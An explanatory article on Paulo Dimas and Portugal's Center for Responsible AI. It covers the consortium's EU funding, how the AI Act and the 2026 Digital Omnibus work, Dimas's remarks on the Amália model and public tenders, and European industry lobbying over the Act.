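# Paulo Dimas on the EU AI Act and European AI Regulation

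## Paulo Dimas, the Center for Responsible AI and the EU AI Act

Paulo Dimas is a technology executive in Lisbon and chief executive of the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese consortium in which startups, research centres and large companies develop AI products, partly with European Union money. The Center uses "responsible AI" to mean AI that is explainable, fair, trustworthy and sustainable. Dimas, whose background is in software products rather than law, comments publicly on how Europe should regulate AI. In practice, this means the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the Union's general law on AI, which has been in force since 1 August 2024.

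Paulo Dimas joined the translation company Unbabel in September 2015 as head of product, later became its vice-president of product innovation, and took over the Center in April 2023, according to *Paulo Dimas*, his profile on the professional-profile site The Org. Such profiles are weak evidence, but the April 2023 date fits other sources. Unbabel's press release *Responsible artificial intelligence in Portugal appoints board* (2023), from that May, lists him on the Center's Executive Committee under his Unbabel title, and by December the Lisbon news site Mensagem de Lisboa (2023) called him the Center's CEO. He has since left Unbabel. CMU Portugal (2026), a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University, described that job in the past tense in a biography for a talk in May 2026. The technology group AI.PT listed him in March 2026 as founder of Halo NeuroAI and CEO of the Center, and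 he was still the Center's CEO in October, when he spoke to the business daily Jornal de Negócios for *Criar um organismo internacional para supervisionar a IA será "muito difícil"* (2026).

Halo is a neural interface for people who can neither speak nor type. It picks up bioelectrical signals without surgery, and generative AI turns the patterns into language. Luís Oliveira, who had lost his speech to the nerve disease ALS, demonstrated Halo at a United Nations summit in May 2024, according to *PRR Projects* by INESC-ID, a Lisbon research institute and consortium member. The Center for Responsible AI grew partly out of Halo, whose founder, Dimas, is also the spokesman for all the consortium's products. According to Mensagem de Lisboa, Dimas pressed Unbabel's chief executive, Vasco Pedro, to put more resources into Halo around 2021. The two met a Portuguese minister, who liked the concept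 and urged them to think bigger, and Dimas then had the idea of making the project part of what became the consortium. The Center's slides from March 2025 present Halo as both an Unbabel spin-off and a consortium product.

### The consortium and its money

Unbabel announced the consortium in November 2022 at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. The founding list in Unbabel (2022) had eleven startups. Two of them, Sword Health and Feedzai, were "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars. The other nine were Unbabel itself, Priberam, NeuralShift, YooniK, YData, Visor.ai, Emotai, Automaise and Apres. Eight research centres joined the startups, including INESC-ID, the Champalimaud Foundation and Fraunhofer Portugal. So did the law firm Vieira de Almeida and five large organisations that would try out the products: the drug maker BIAL, the São João hospital centre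 in Porto, the private hospital group Luz Saúde, the hotel group Pestana and the retailer Sonae. By May 2023, Apres was no longer on the list, leaving ten startups.

The members work in small groups, one for each product. Halo's group consisted of Unbabel, five research centres and the São João hospital. People from companies have had most of the say in running the Center. Of the four members of the first Executive Committee, two came from Unbabel (Dimas and the financial director), one was a founder of Sword Health, and only André Martins, of the Institute of Telecommunications, came from a research centre. The Center also has an Ethics Council, whose first members included Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI.

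Unbabel led the consortium until the company was sold. The American language company TransPerfect (2025) announced on 22 August 2025 that it had bought Unbabel, and the Center then had to find another leader. ECO News' *Sword Health proposed to take over leadership of Unbabel's AI consortium* (2025), from 16 October, gives the purchase as the reason. IAPMEI, the Portuguese agency that coordinates grants of this kind, was still reviewing the request then. It must have agreed within a few months, because INESC-ID's February project sheet, *Center for Responsible AI* (2026), lists Sword Health as leader.

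Dimas kept his position after the change because the name "Center for Responsible AI" covers both a company-led consortium and a non-profit association. According to Lusa's *AI consortium has 18 products, expects to bill €39M in 2027* (2026), Dimas is president and chief executive of the association and, in that capacity, also acts as the consortium's spokesperson.

The public grant is 51.49 million euros, non-repayable, and comes from the Recovery and Resilience Plan, Portugal's programme for spending EU pandemic-recovery money. The state had paid out 42.71 million euros by May 2026, according to *Center for Responsible AI*, the project's entry on the state spending portal Mais Transparência. The grant covers about two thirds of the total investment, which INESC-ID puts at 77.7 million euros, and the members are to provide the rest. Dimas told Lusa in July 2026 that the members had invested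 66 million euros by the end of March, more than 20 million of it private. By ECO News' count, Unbabel had received 14.13 million of the 37.75 million euros paid out by late August 2025, Sword Health 6.57 million, and Priberam, in third place, 2.38 million. The project's official end date was 30 June 2026.

Dimas speaks for companies that the AI Act regulates and for an EU-funded project, and he has his own company in the same field. The project also aimed from the start to influence the rules. In its 2022 announcement, Unbabel promised a contribution to EU legislation on AI, and the objectives on INESC-ID's project sheet include making Portugal a world leader in responsible-AI policy in order to influence European regulation. The EU therefore helped fund a project that openly set out to shape EU law, which is not improper but is relevant to a reader of his remarks. These interests do not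 all favor lighter regulation. A startup saves money when it has fewer legal duties, but a consortium that promotes itself as responsible could gain from rules that burden careless competitors. It is unclear whether the grant makes Dimas less critical of the EU.

### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next tier, only if those systems meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. Article 50 sets transparency duties for a third group, mainly chatbots and generators of images, sound or text. The Act requires very little of all other systems.

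An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III covers uses in areas such as biometrics, education, recruitment, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices. AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

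The duties then depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it in its work and has lighter duties. In the consortium, the startups are the natural providers, and the hospitals, hotels and shops that adopt the products are deployers. The provider must judge whether a system is high-risk, based on the purpose it gives the system in manuals, contracts and advertising. Citing the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown warns in *EU AI Act News* (2026) that a system marketed as suitable for any purpose will be high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. In the guidelines' recruitment examples, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision, but a tool that looks for discriminatory wording in a job advertisement is not.

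Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. The exception is biometrics, where a "notified body", an outside organisation that national authorities have approved to do such assessments, may have to take part. AI inside a regulated product goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. This matters to the consortium because much of its business is in health. Halo would follow this route if its maker sells it as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

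Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or audio. Providers must keep technical documentation, among other duties, but providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

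Two other parts of the Act are meant to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones. The first is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time before release, under a plan agreed with the authorities and with safeguards in place. A sandbox may include supervised real-world trials. The second is a set of concessions on paperwork and fines. Small firms can file their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, and can use a simpler version of the quality-management system that the Act requires of high-risk providers.

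Both parts date in their current form from July 2026, when the EU amended the Act for the first time through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment opened the simpler quality system, previously limited to the very smallest companies, to all small and medium-sized enterprises. It also extended several other concessions, including the simplified form, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition. However, the simpler quality system is open only to firms without partner or linked enterprises, so Unbabel, as part of TransPerfect, would presumably not qualify.

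The Omnibus also changes a rule that bears directly on the Center's stated principles. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, for example, a developer may need data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends that permission, under the same safeguards, to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems, but it doesn't require anyone outside the high-risk class to look for bias.

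### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus is best known for its delays. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the version it had agreed with the member states' governments on 16 June 2026, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. The lawmakers' stated reason for the delays was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. They argued that starting on time would have raised costs without justification.

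The adopted text delays the requirements for the uses in Annex III by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The requirements themselves remain, as the Portuguese government stressed in its summary for organisations, *Revised European Union AI Act* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans under Article 5; duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
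| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Openness duties under Article 50; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a working sandbox; deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
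| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to disclose that it is fake. Providers of systems that generate text, sound or images must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. A generative product such as Halo may well be subject to these duties now, long before anyone has to decide whether it is high-risk.

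An older clause, which the Omnibus clarified, could matter to the Center's companies as much as the delay. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A startup that launches an Annex III product before December 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private customers without a conformity assessment, though few AI companies can keep a design unchanged for long.

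## What Dimas has said in interviews and talks

Dimas mostly talks in public about products and only occasionally about regulation. His clearest remarks on regulation date from October 2026, when he told Jornal de Negócios that an international supervisor for AI would be very difficult to create. He also called for more pragmatic rules. In July he had spoken to Lusa at greater length about what Portugal needs to compete in AI, discussing how the state buys technology and who controls it.

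### From the launch to early 2026

When the consortium launched in November 2022, Dimas was still a vice-president at Unbabel. In Unbabel's announcement, he called the new Center the largest of its kind in the world and promised a "virtuous circle" between startups and research centres. He said his aim was to put Portugal at the forefront of AI. Unbabel also promised there to contribute to EU legislation, but Dimas's own statement was about products and talent.

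Two months later, on 18 January 2023, Dimas took part in a webinar debate on the future of AI rules in the EU. The hosts were Vieira de Almeida (VdA), the consortium's law firm, and APDC, a Portuguese association for the communications industry. The AI Act was still a proposal, and the Commission had just proposed two directives on liability, which would help settle who pays when an AI system harms a consumer. According to the programme, VdA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), one of the firm's advisers presented the planned law before Dimas debated with Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs and Rui Lopes, chief executive of AgentifAI. The programme lists the questions but not the answers, so it shows only that Dimas was discussing EU regulation before he ran the Center.

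Dimas joined a roundtable on responsible AI at Web Summit in November 2023. Altice Labs, a technology company that also took part, reported that the panel discussed Portugal's ability to handle AI and a "gradual, but systematic" adoption of responsible AI. The participants agreed at the end to cooperate. Altice Labs attributed no particular opinion to Dimas.

For three other appearances, the organisers' announcements give a title and at most a few lines of description or biography. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Wednesdays@DEI* (2024) lists a talk he gave at the Lisbon engineering school in March 2024. That year he was also on a panel at SIM Conference (2024) called "Responsible AI: What's the role of startups?", which the organisers said would "navigate regulatory compliance". AI.PT announced that his March 2026 talk would cover opportunities, real products and "the risks we must address".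 Organisers often write such texts themselves, so they are not reliable evidence of a speaker's opinion.

An undated Business IT interview quotes Dimas in its headline: *«Estamos a introduzir máquinas para substituir o trabalho repetitivo cognitivo»* ("We are introducing machines to replace repetitive cognitive work"). This comment is about jobs, which the AI Act mostly does not address. The Act covers AI that employers use to recruit or manage people, but it does not restrict automation as such.

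### Amália and sovereignty

Dimas gave two of the Lusa interviews on 1 July 2026, the day Amália was due to launch in Lisbon. Amália is a Portuguese large language model, a system trained on text to produce text. When asked what Amália was for, Dimas gave three reasons, and "all of them relate to sovereignty", according to Lusa's *Sovereign LLM 'Amália' débuts Wednesday* (2026).

Dimas began by saying that a model trained on whatever Portuguese is online will tend to write Brazilian Portuguese, because Brazil has about twenty times Portugal's population. He said several startups had already asked the Center how to use Amália because their customers want European Portuguese.

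His second reason was culture, including what he called "our morality", a word he borrowed from the Pope. He wanted Amália to give people accurate information, for example about the benefits of vaccines, and implied that other models might not. His third reason was that he would rather keep Portuguese citizens' data on Portuguese infrastructure than send it to the clouds of big American technology companies.

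Dimas was careful not to oversell Amália, telling Lusa that it "is not a ChatGPT" and that nobody should expect it to win gold at the Maths Olympiad. He called it relatively small, at 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the team plans a version with 22 billion. It builds on EuroLLM, an earlier model for the languages of the European Union. The uses he described are also modest. Teachers can get help with lesson plans and summaries, and citizens will use it indirectly through the assistant on the government's website.

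Dimas explained in Lusa's *Amália LLM available for anyone working in AI* (2026) that the model is also open in three ways. Anyone can extend it, for instance into a model for legal work. They can also use the same method to build a different model, which he suggested calling Eusébio, presumably after the footballer. The training data is open to inspection and reuse too. Dimas did not mention the AI Act, which exempts providers of open general-purpose models from some duties.

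Dimas said it was "extremely important" to make clear that the Center did not build Amália. He described himself as "the person who brings partners together". The Center had held a workshop on language technology, chaired by André Martins, where researchers and public officials agreed that Portugal needed its own model. The prime minister backed the idea and announced it at Web Summit. Two research centres started the work, and three more joined to develop uses in education, science and the media. Dimas acknowledged that Amália had "many detractors" but wanted it to be a national flagship for AI.

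His argument implies that the state should pay for the larger version and the computers that run it, and that public bodies should choose it over more capable foreign products. The strength of his case depends on the kind of sovereignty. The case for language is the easiest to check, since anyone can compare Amália's Portuguese with that of other models. His example for culture is weak, because the benefits of vaccines are a matter of fact, not of Portuguese values. He also did not tell Lusa who would decide what those values are when the Portuguese disagree.

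Data sovereignty depends mainly on where a model runs, and much less on who trained it. A hospital could run an open model from another country on its own servers and keep every record in Portugal. If it used Amália through an American cloud company, the data would still leave Portuguese control. Keeping data in Portugal is a good argument for Portuguese computing infrastructure and open models, but it is not enough to show that the country needs its own model.

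### Public tenders

In the interview of 2 July, Lusa's *State calls for tender not aimed at startups* (2026), Dimas complained about how the Portuguese state buys technology. He said that most public calls for tender, particularly in health, "are not designed for startups" but are "essentially designed for large consultancy firms". He argued that they therefore do not encourage new Portuguese products, which he sees as Portugal's only way to compete globally. He called the problem "a curse that haunts us".

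Dimas said that innovative products have to outlive the project that paid for them, and that "either they are used, or they create economic value, or else they die". A consultancy typically sells its staff's time to build what a client has specified, whereas a startup tries to sell the same product to many clients. The startup therefore needs a first large customer who will accept something new, and in Portuguese health care that customer is often a public hospital.

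Dimas did not give Lusa an example of a tender that had excluded a startup, or say which conditions are the problem. Common obstacles in public purchasing include requirements for high turnover or a long list of earlier contracts, and contracts too big for a small firm to deliver alone. The EU's 2014 procurement directive, which applies to larger contracts, already offers some remedies. A public buyer normally may not require a yearly turnover of more than twice the contract's value, and must explain a decision not to split the contract into lots. The directive also provides for "innovation partnerships", in which the buyer pays a company to develop a product and then buys it. If Portuguese hospitals seldom use these options, they could do much of what Dimas wants without a new law.

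The consortium is partly a way around the problem. The São João hospital centre was a founding member, so startups could run pilots there, presumably without first winning an open tender. Dimas said the Center's mission includes overcoming the difficulties of getting startups' products adopted in the public sector, and that it creates "relationships of trust" between its partners. But the publicly funded project had officially ended two days before the interview, and a product piloted in a hospital still needs a buyer. Dimas's complaint therefore serves the companies he speaks for and his own company, Halo. It may still be right, but without examples or figures it rests on the word of someone who stands to benefit.

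It also differs from a demand to buy European. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission wrote that public contracts should promote a European preference in critical sectors and technologies. Such a preference would fit Dimas's wish to depend less on American clouds, but it would do little about his complaint over tenders, because it would help a large European consultancy as much as a startup in Lisbon.

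Neither complaint is about the AI Act. A ministry could rewrite its tender conditions without changing the Act, and the arguments for Amália would be the same if the Act did not exist. The Act was in the news when Dimas explained to a national news agency what holds Portuguese startups back, because the European Parliament had adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI about two weeks earlier. If he considered the Act their main obstacle, this was a natural place to mention it. His silence is only weak evidence that he did not, since a journalist chooses the questions and decides which answers to print.

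### The October 2026 interview

On 16 October 2026, Jornal de Negócios published an interview with Dimas under a headline about the international supervision of AI. Dimas said it would be "muito difícil" (very difficult) to create an international body for this. According to the newspaper's summary, his main reason is that the United States, China and Europe approach the subject differently, and he wants more pragmatic rules that can keep up with technological change. Only "muito difícil" is in quotation marks, and the call for pragmatic rules is the newspaper's paraphrase. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions the AI Act.

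A month earlier, Portugal's national ethics council had called for world governance of AI, according to Observador's *Conselho Nacional de Ética pede "governança mundial" para a Inteligência Artificial* (2026). Dimas may or may not have had that appeal in mind. He predicted that an international body would be hard to create, but he could still want one.

The differences he pointed to are real. The EU has one general AI law for all sectors, China has separate rules for particular services such as generative AI, and the United States has no general federal law on AI. But countries don't need identical laws to share an institution. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, during the Cold War. Dimas's argument is strongest against a body that would license or forbid AI systems, because its members would first have to agree on what to forbid,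 and much weaker against one that only compares test results or collects reports of accidents.

His doubt also does not affect supervision under the AI Act, which national authorities and the European Commission carry out. Portugal gave its part of the work to ANACOM, the telecoms regulator, in September 2025, as the law firm CMS notes in *AI laws and regulation in Portugal*.

Observador also reported a warning from Maria do Céu Patrão that people with a direct financial interest in AI will say Europe has too much regulation. Dimas has such an interest. According to the newspaper, he wants more pragmatic rules, but whether that means he thinks there is too much regulation depends on what "pragmatic" means.

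### What "pragmatic rules" could mean in law

"Pragmatic" has no legal definition. Someone who wants a more pragmatic AI Act could be asking for faster updates, clearer guidance, fewer duties or later deadlines, and these would help different companies. Dimas may also have meant something other than the Act. The headline topic was international supervision, so the "rules" could be an agreement among several countries, and a pragmatic version might be short and cover only a few dangers.

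If he did mean EU law, faster updating fits best, because the summary describes the rules he wants as able to keep up with technology. Fully amending the Act is slow. The Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even under deadline pressure. The Commission can change some details faster through delegated acts, which Parliament or the member states' governments can block but not rewrite. It can use them to add high-risk uses to Annex III or remove them. It can also change the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, a figure that technical progress could easily make obsolete. Lawmakers could make the Act faster to update by moving more of its details into delegated acts, but Parliament would have less control, and companies would be less certain that a product designed for today's rules will satisfy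 next year's.

Some researchers think the Act is adaptable enough already. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) presents the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new and its harms are still unknown, and hard to change once they are known. Its examples of adaptive mechanisms include regulatory sandboxes, real-world testing and support for small firms. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted to use sandboxes and real-world tests more widely and to set up an EU-level sandbox from 2028. These measures only partly meet the wish for rules that keep up with the technology, because the legal requirements are unchanged when a test ends.

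Dimas could also plausibly have meant clearer guidance. The Commission can replace its guidelines without amending the law, so they can follow the technology more closely. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on interviews, reports that small companies often struggle to tell which rules apply to a particular use and how to show compliance with several laws at once. One of its examples is the overlap between the AI Act and the law on medical devices, which matters for a consortium with so many health products. In the preface to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's full study of the same title, the foundation's project manager Asena Soydaş stresses that simplification does not mean deregulation "but rather more precise regulation". That view is consistent with what Dimas has said about responsible AI, but the newspaper's summary doesn't mention unclear rules.

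Executives often mean fewer duties when they ask for pragmatism, and concern about the pace of technology can lead to that position. Pedro Cunha of the Portuguese company Bright Pixel, who did discuss the AI Act by name, told Lusa (2026) in May that, given the "dizzying pace" of technology, regulation "cannot kill companies and startups by creating excessive barriers". He also wanted to keep regulation, so that AI does not become "the wild west". Dimas, as Jornal de Negócios summarised him, shares the concern about pace but does not mention barriers. His words are compatible with wanting fewer duties, since a law with fewer and broader duties might well age better than a detailed one, but they do not show that he wants this.

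Of the things Dimas could mean by more pragmatic rules, later deadlines are the least likely. He was still asking for such rules in October, after the EU had already postponed the main high-risk duties. A delay gives companies and standards bodies time to prepare, but it leaves the requirements unchanged while the technology keeps changing.

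## What the Center's documents ask for, compared with other European industry

The Center's documents are more specific about the AI Act than Dimas has been in interviews. The document most closely tied to him is *The Center for Responsible AI Project* (Henriques, Farinha and colleagues, 2024), a two-page project description for a machine-translation conference in June 2024. Dimas is the last of its ten authors, all of whom gave Unbabel as their affiliation.

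The authors want to make Europe a global leader in responsible AI and to influence its regulation. They argue that AI's risks hold back its use in fields such as the life sciences, where a wrong decision can endanger a life, so technology that reduces those risks should also open markets. They expect regulation to be "key to the future development of AI products", but don't say which rules they want. They also promise to help translate the AI Act into legislation, although an EU regulation applies directly and leaves national lawmakers only a few matters, such as naming authorities and setting fines. They list a position letter with recommendations for the Act among the project's results.

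### The position letter

That letter, the Center for Responsible AI's *EU AI Act Position Letter*, is undated. It comments on the text that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, so the Center wrote it after that date, probably before negotiators agreed on the Act in December. The letter names the whole consortium as its author. Dimas was already running the Center and presumably approved the letter, but nothing shows that he wrote any of it.

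The Center supported the Act's goals and asked first for permission to test high-risk products in real-world conditions. Startups improve a product by giving it to early customers and responding to their feedback, and the Center feared that having to do all of this inside a sandbox would slow them down. Article 2(5d) of Parliament's text exempted research and testing from the Act, but not real-world tests. The Center overstated the clause by reading it as a complete ban on such tests, though the effect on a startup would have been similar, because an unfinished product can hardly meet the requirements for a finished one. Article 60 of the final Act largely solves the problem by letting a provider test an Annex III system outside a sandbox for up to six months, with one possible extension, if the authorities approve the plan and, as a rule, the participants give informed consent.

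Its next requests concerned foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Parliament wanted to exempt open-source components from the Act, but not open-source foundation models. The Center replied that startups use open-source software to compete with large corporations, and asked lawmakers to let the open-source community develop such models without restriction. It also wanted exceptions from the duty to build in safeguards, because developers would need people to rate large numbers of a model's answers, which startups and research centres would struggle to pay for. The final Act partly met these requests by exempting most open models from some duties.

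The Center did not get the copyright rule it proposed. Parliament wanted developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. The Center instead proposed a general duty to obey existing intellectual-property law, with documented checks and possible audits. The final Act requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, even if the model is open source. The Center's proposal is hard to reconcile with its emphasis on trustworthy AI. A regulator can use an audit to check whether a developer used data lawfully, but a writer who doesn't know that a book is in the data won't know to complain. The Center cited practical difficulties, existing agreements and commercial interests. Its leading member, Unbabel, developed language models itself. Three years later, Dimas presented the open training data of Amália, the Portuguese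 model, as one of its advantages.

The Center wanted more regulation of AI's environmental impact. It complained that the first draft of the Act had ignored this impact and that Parliament's improvements were too narrow. It asked for measures covering every AI system under the Act, which would be voluntary for systems with little risk. The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy use, but leaves most other environmental measures to voluntary codes.

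The fifth recommendation is for clearer rules and for "making Annex III even more dynamic". Annex III lists high-risk uses, and a more dynamic list could grow as well as shrink. This recommendation is the closest match in the Center's documents to Dimas's call in October 2026 for pragmatic rules that keep up with technology.

Open-source developers wanted much the same as the Center. Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and others published a joint paper on 26 July 2023, which Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) introduces. Like the Center, they asked for limited real-world testing, through a change to Article 2(5d), and for lighter duties for open-source foundation models, according to the list of requests EleutherAI published. Either group may have drawn on the other. The overlap makes it hard to credit the Center with Article 60, especially since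 the member states' governments had already proposed allowing such tests.

### BridgeAI and the VdA guide

Two later works on applying the Act come from partners of the Center and should not be credited to Dimas. The first is from BridgeAI, a publicly funded project that used the Center's products as case studies. BridgeAI's four coordinators were Helena Moniz of the University of Lisbon and INESC-ID, Joana Lamego of the Champalimaud Foundation, and Nuno André and António Novais of Unbabel, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *Portuguese project aims to train for AI literacy*. All but Lamego also signed the 2024 paper with Dimas.

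BridgeAI recommended tools for assessing risk, a regulatory sandbox, a survey of what citizens know about AI, and "red teams", specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In preliminary recommendations reported by The News, it also proposed organising Portugal's "technological free zones", areas where companies can test new technology, by sector instead of by place. This could make a large difference to a health startup such as Sword Health, which ran a telerehabilitation pilot at São João Hospital in Porto and then extended it to Cova da Beira, on the other side of the country. A zone around Porto would cover only the first hospital, while a zone for digital health could cover both under one set of conditions.

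The government has since planned measures similar to two of the recommendations. Its national AI agenda schedules sandboxes for the second half of 2026 and includes an implementation guide with risk-assessment tools, according to Andersen's *Portugal Approves National Artificial Intelligence Agenda and 2026–2030 Action Plan*. BridgeAI may have had some influence, since one of its partners was ANACOM, the regulator now in charge of Portugal's part of the supervision. But the Act requires every member state to have a sandbox, so Portugal would have needed one anyway.

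The other work is *Beyond the AI Act*, a guide of about eighty pages that VdA, the consortium's law firm, developed within the Center and published in July 2026. It follows an AI system through development, sale and use in 52 questions. Most questions come with a checklist and a method for rating risks. The company rates how likely a harm is, from "rare" to "highly likely", and how severe it would be, from "low" to "very high". A matrix combines the two ratings into a score.

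Suppose a startup sells hospitals a tool that suggests codes for patients' records, and reaches the question on human oversight. It would first set a goal, such as having a person check every code, and decide which experts it needs, perhaps a doctor and an interface designer. Then it would describe what could go wrong and rate the risk. For example, it might rate busy staff approving wrong codes without reading them as "likely" and of "medium" severity. It would write a remedy next to the resulting score, such as making staff open the relevant page of the record before they can approve a code.

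This exercise could catch a design fault early, when it is easy to fix. But the company assigns the ratings itself, and a startup that badly needs the sale has a reason to choose "possible" over "likely". The guide also leaves out AI models themselves, which many of the Center's requests in 2023 were about. VdA offers products and services to complement the guide, so the firm has a commercial interest in the problems the guide describes. These include working out which systems are high-risk and how the Act overlaps with other laws. Many companies with nothing to sell on the subject have the same complaints.

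### What other companies asked for

Large companies wanted deeper changes than the Center did. On 30 June 2023, Shin (2023) reported in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* that more than 150 executives had signed the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*. The signatories included the heads of Renault and Siemens and the founders of the French AI company Mistral. Two more joint letters followed in November, when negotiators were close to a deal. The technology trade body DIGITALEUROPE (2023) and its co-signatories sent one. The other, *Joint letter from European industry players* (CIP, 2023), is on the website of the Portuguese business confederation CIP.

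By 2025 the Act was law, and companies mostly asked for more time. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) mentions that dozens of startups, including Synthesia and Lovable, called for a pause. Days later, on 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives published a letter called "Stop the Clock", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, led by the investment firm General Catalyst. Its signatories included Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and, again, Mistral. Small companies made a separate appeal in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*.

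| Source | What it wanted for the rules | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Responsible AI, 2023 | Kept, with some cuts and stronger environmental rules | Real-world testing; relief for open-source models |
| *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, June 2023 | Cut | Broad principles, with an expert body to apply them |
| CIP, November 2023 | Cut for general-purpose AI | Rules only for high-risk uses |
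| DIGITALEUROPE, November 2023 | Simplified | Less overlap with product-safety laws |
| Startups' letter in Sifted, 2025 | Delayed | A pause in enforcement |
| EU AI Champions Initiative, July 2025 | Delayed and simplified | Two more years, for general-purpose models too |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | Kept but delayed | High-risk duties only once standards and sandboxes are ready |

In 2023 the main dispute was over foundation models. The executives objected that Parliament would regulate these models heavily regardless of their use. They accepted safety tests before release, labels on AI-generated content and a duty of care for developers, but thought too little was known about the risks of generative AI to write detailed rules. The Center had a narrower complaint about duties that startups, research centres and open-source developers could not afford to meet, and it did not ask lawmakers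 to replace the Act with principles. It was close to the big companies only on copyright, where DIGITALEUROPE also argued that existing EU law could help.

Dragoş Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, dismissed the executives' letter, saying, "I am convinced they have not carefully read the text" (The Next Web, 2023). Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gave a better answer. She told Shin that without the Act's rules, developers and deployers would bear the full burden of compliance, which would be more likely to stifle innovation. Her point seems to be that if the maker of a large model owes its customers nothing, a startup that builds a medical product on that model has to answer for faults it cannot inspect. The rules for models therefore cost the Center's members money when they train a model, but protect them when they build on someone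 else's.

The executives also argued against regulation on the grounds that language models "shape not only our economy but also our culture", so Europe could not let itself fall behind. Dimas makes almost the same argument, but to explain why Portugal needs its own model, Amália. He has not said publicly what duties the makers of such models should have.

### The argument over delay

The Champions wanted a two-year pause for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU rules and wanted to use the pause to simplify them. The Alliance defended the Act's aims and asked to postpone only the high-risk duties, until at least August 2027 and at least six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready.

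The Alliance made the stronger case because it showed what was missing. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, its secretary general, Toffaletti (2025), counted 15 published standards out of 45. Only eight of the 27 member states had clearly designated their supervisory authorities, and only Spain had a sandbox ready by May 2025. Without a standard, a large company can pay lawyers to interpret the law, but a small one has to guess. These figures justify waiting until the standards, authorities and sandboxes are in place, but not rewriting the law in the meantime.

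The European Commission at first refused any delay, saying that the law set the deadlines. "There is no stop the clock," a spokesman told reporters. Forty-three organisations, including Amnesty International and the consumer body BEUC, then signed the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which opposed a pause. They said that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards and should not benefit from the delay. They cited a campaign group's report on industry's influence over the standards, but gave no evidence that companies had caused the delay. Even if some had, a ten-person startup with no seat on a standards committee would still have no standard to follow. It was harder to dismiss their other warning, that a "targeted" change can grow once lawmakers reopen a law.

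The Digital Omnibus gave each side part of what it wanted. It postponed the main high-risk duties, but the rules for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025, as planned. The new date for Annex III systems, December 2027, is later than the Alliance's minimum, but it is fixed, so small companies could face the same problem again if the standards are still missing. SMEunited, another small-business association, had welcomed the proposal because it would give small firms clear rules and tools before they had to start work on compliance, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025).

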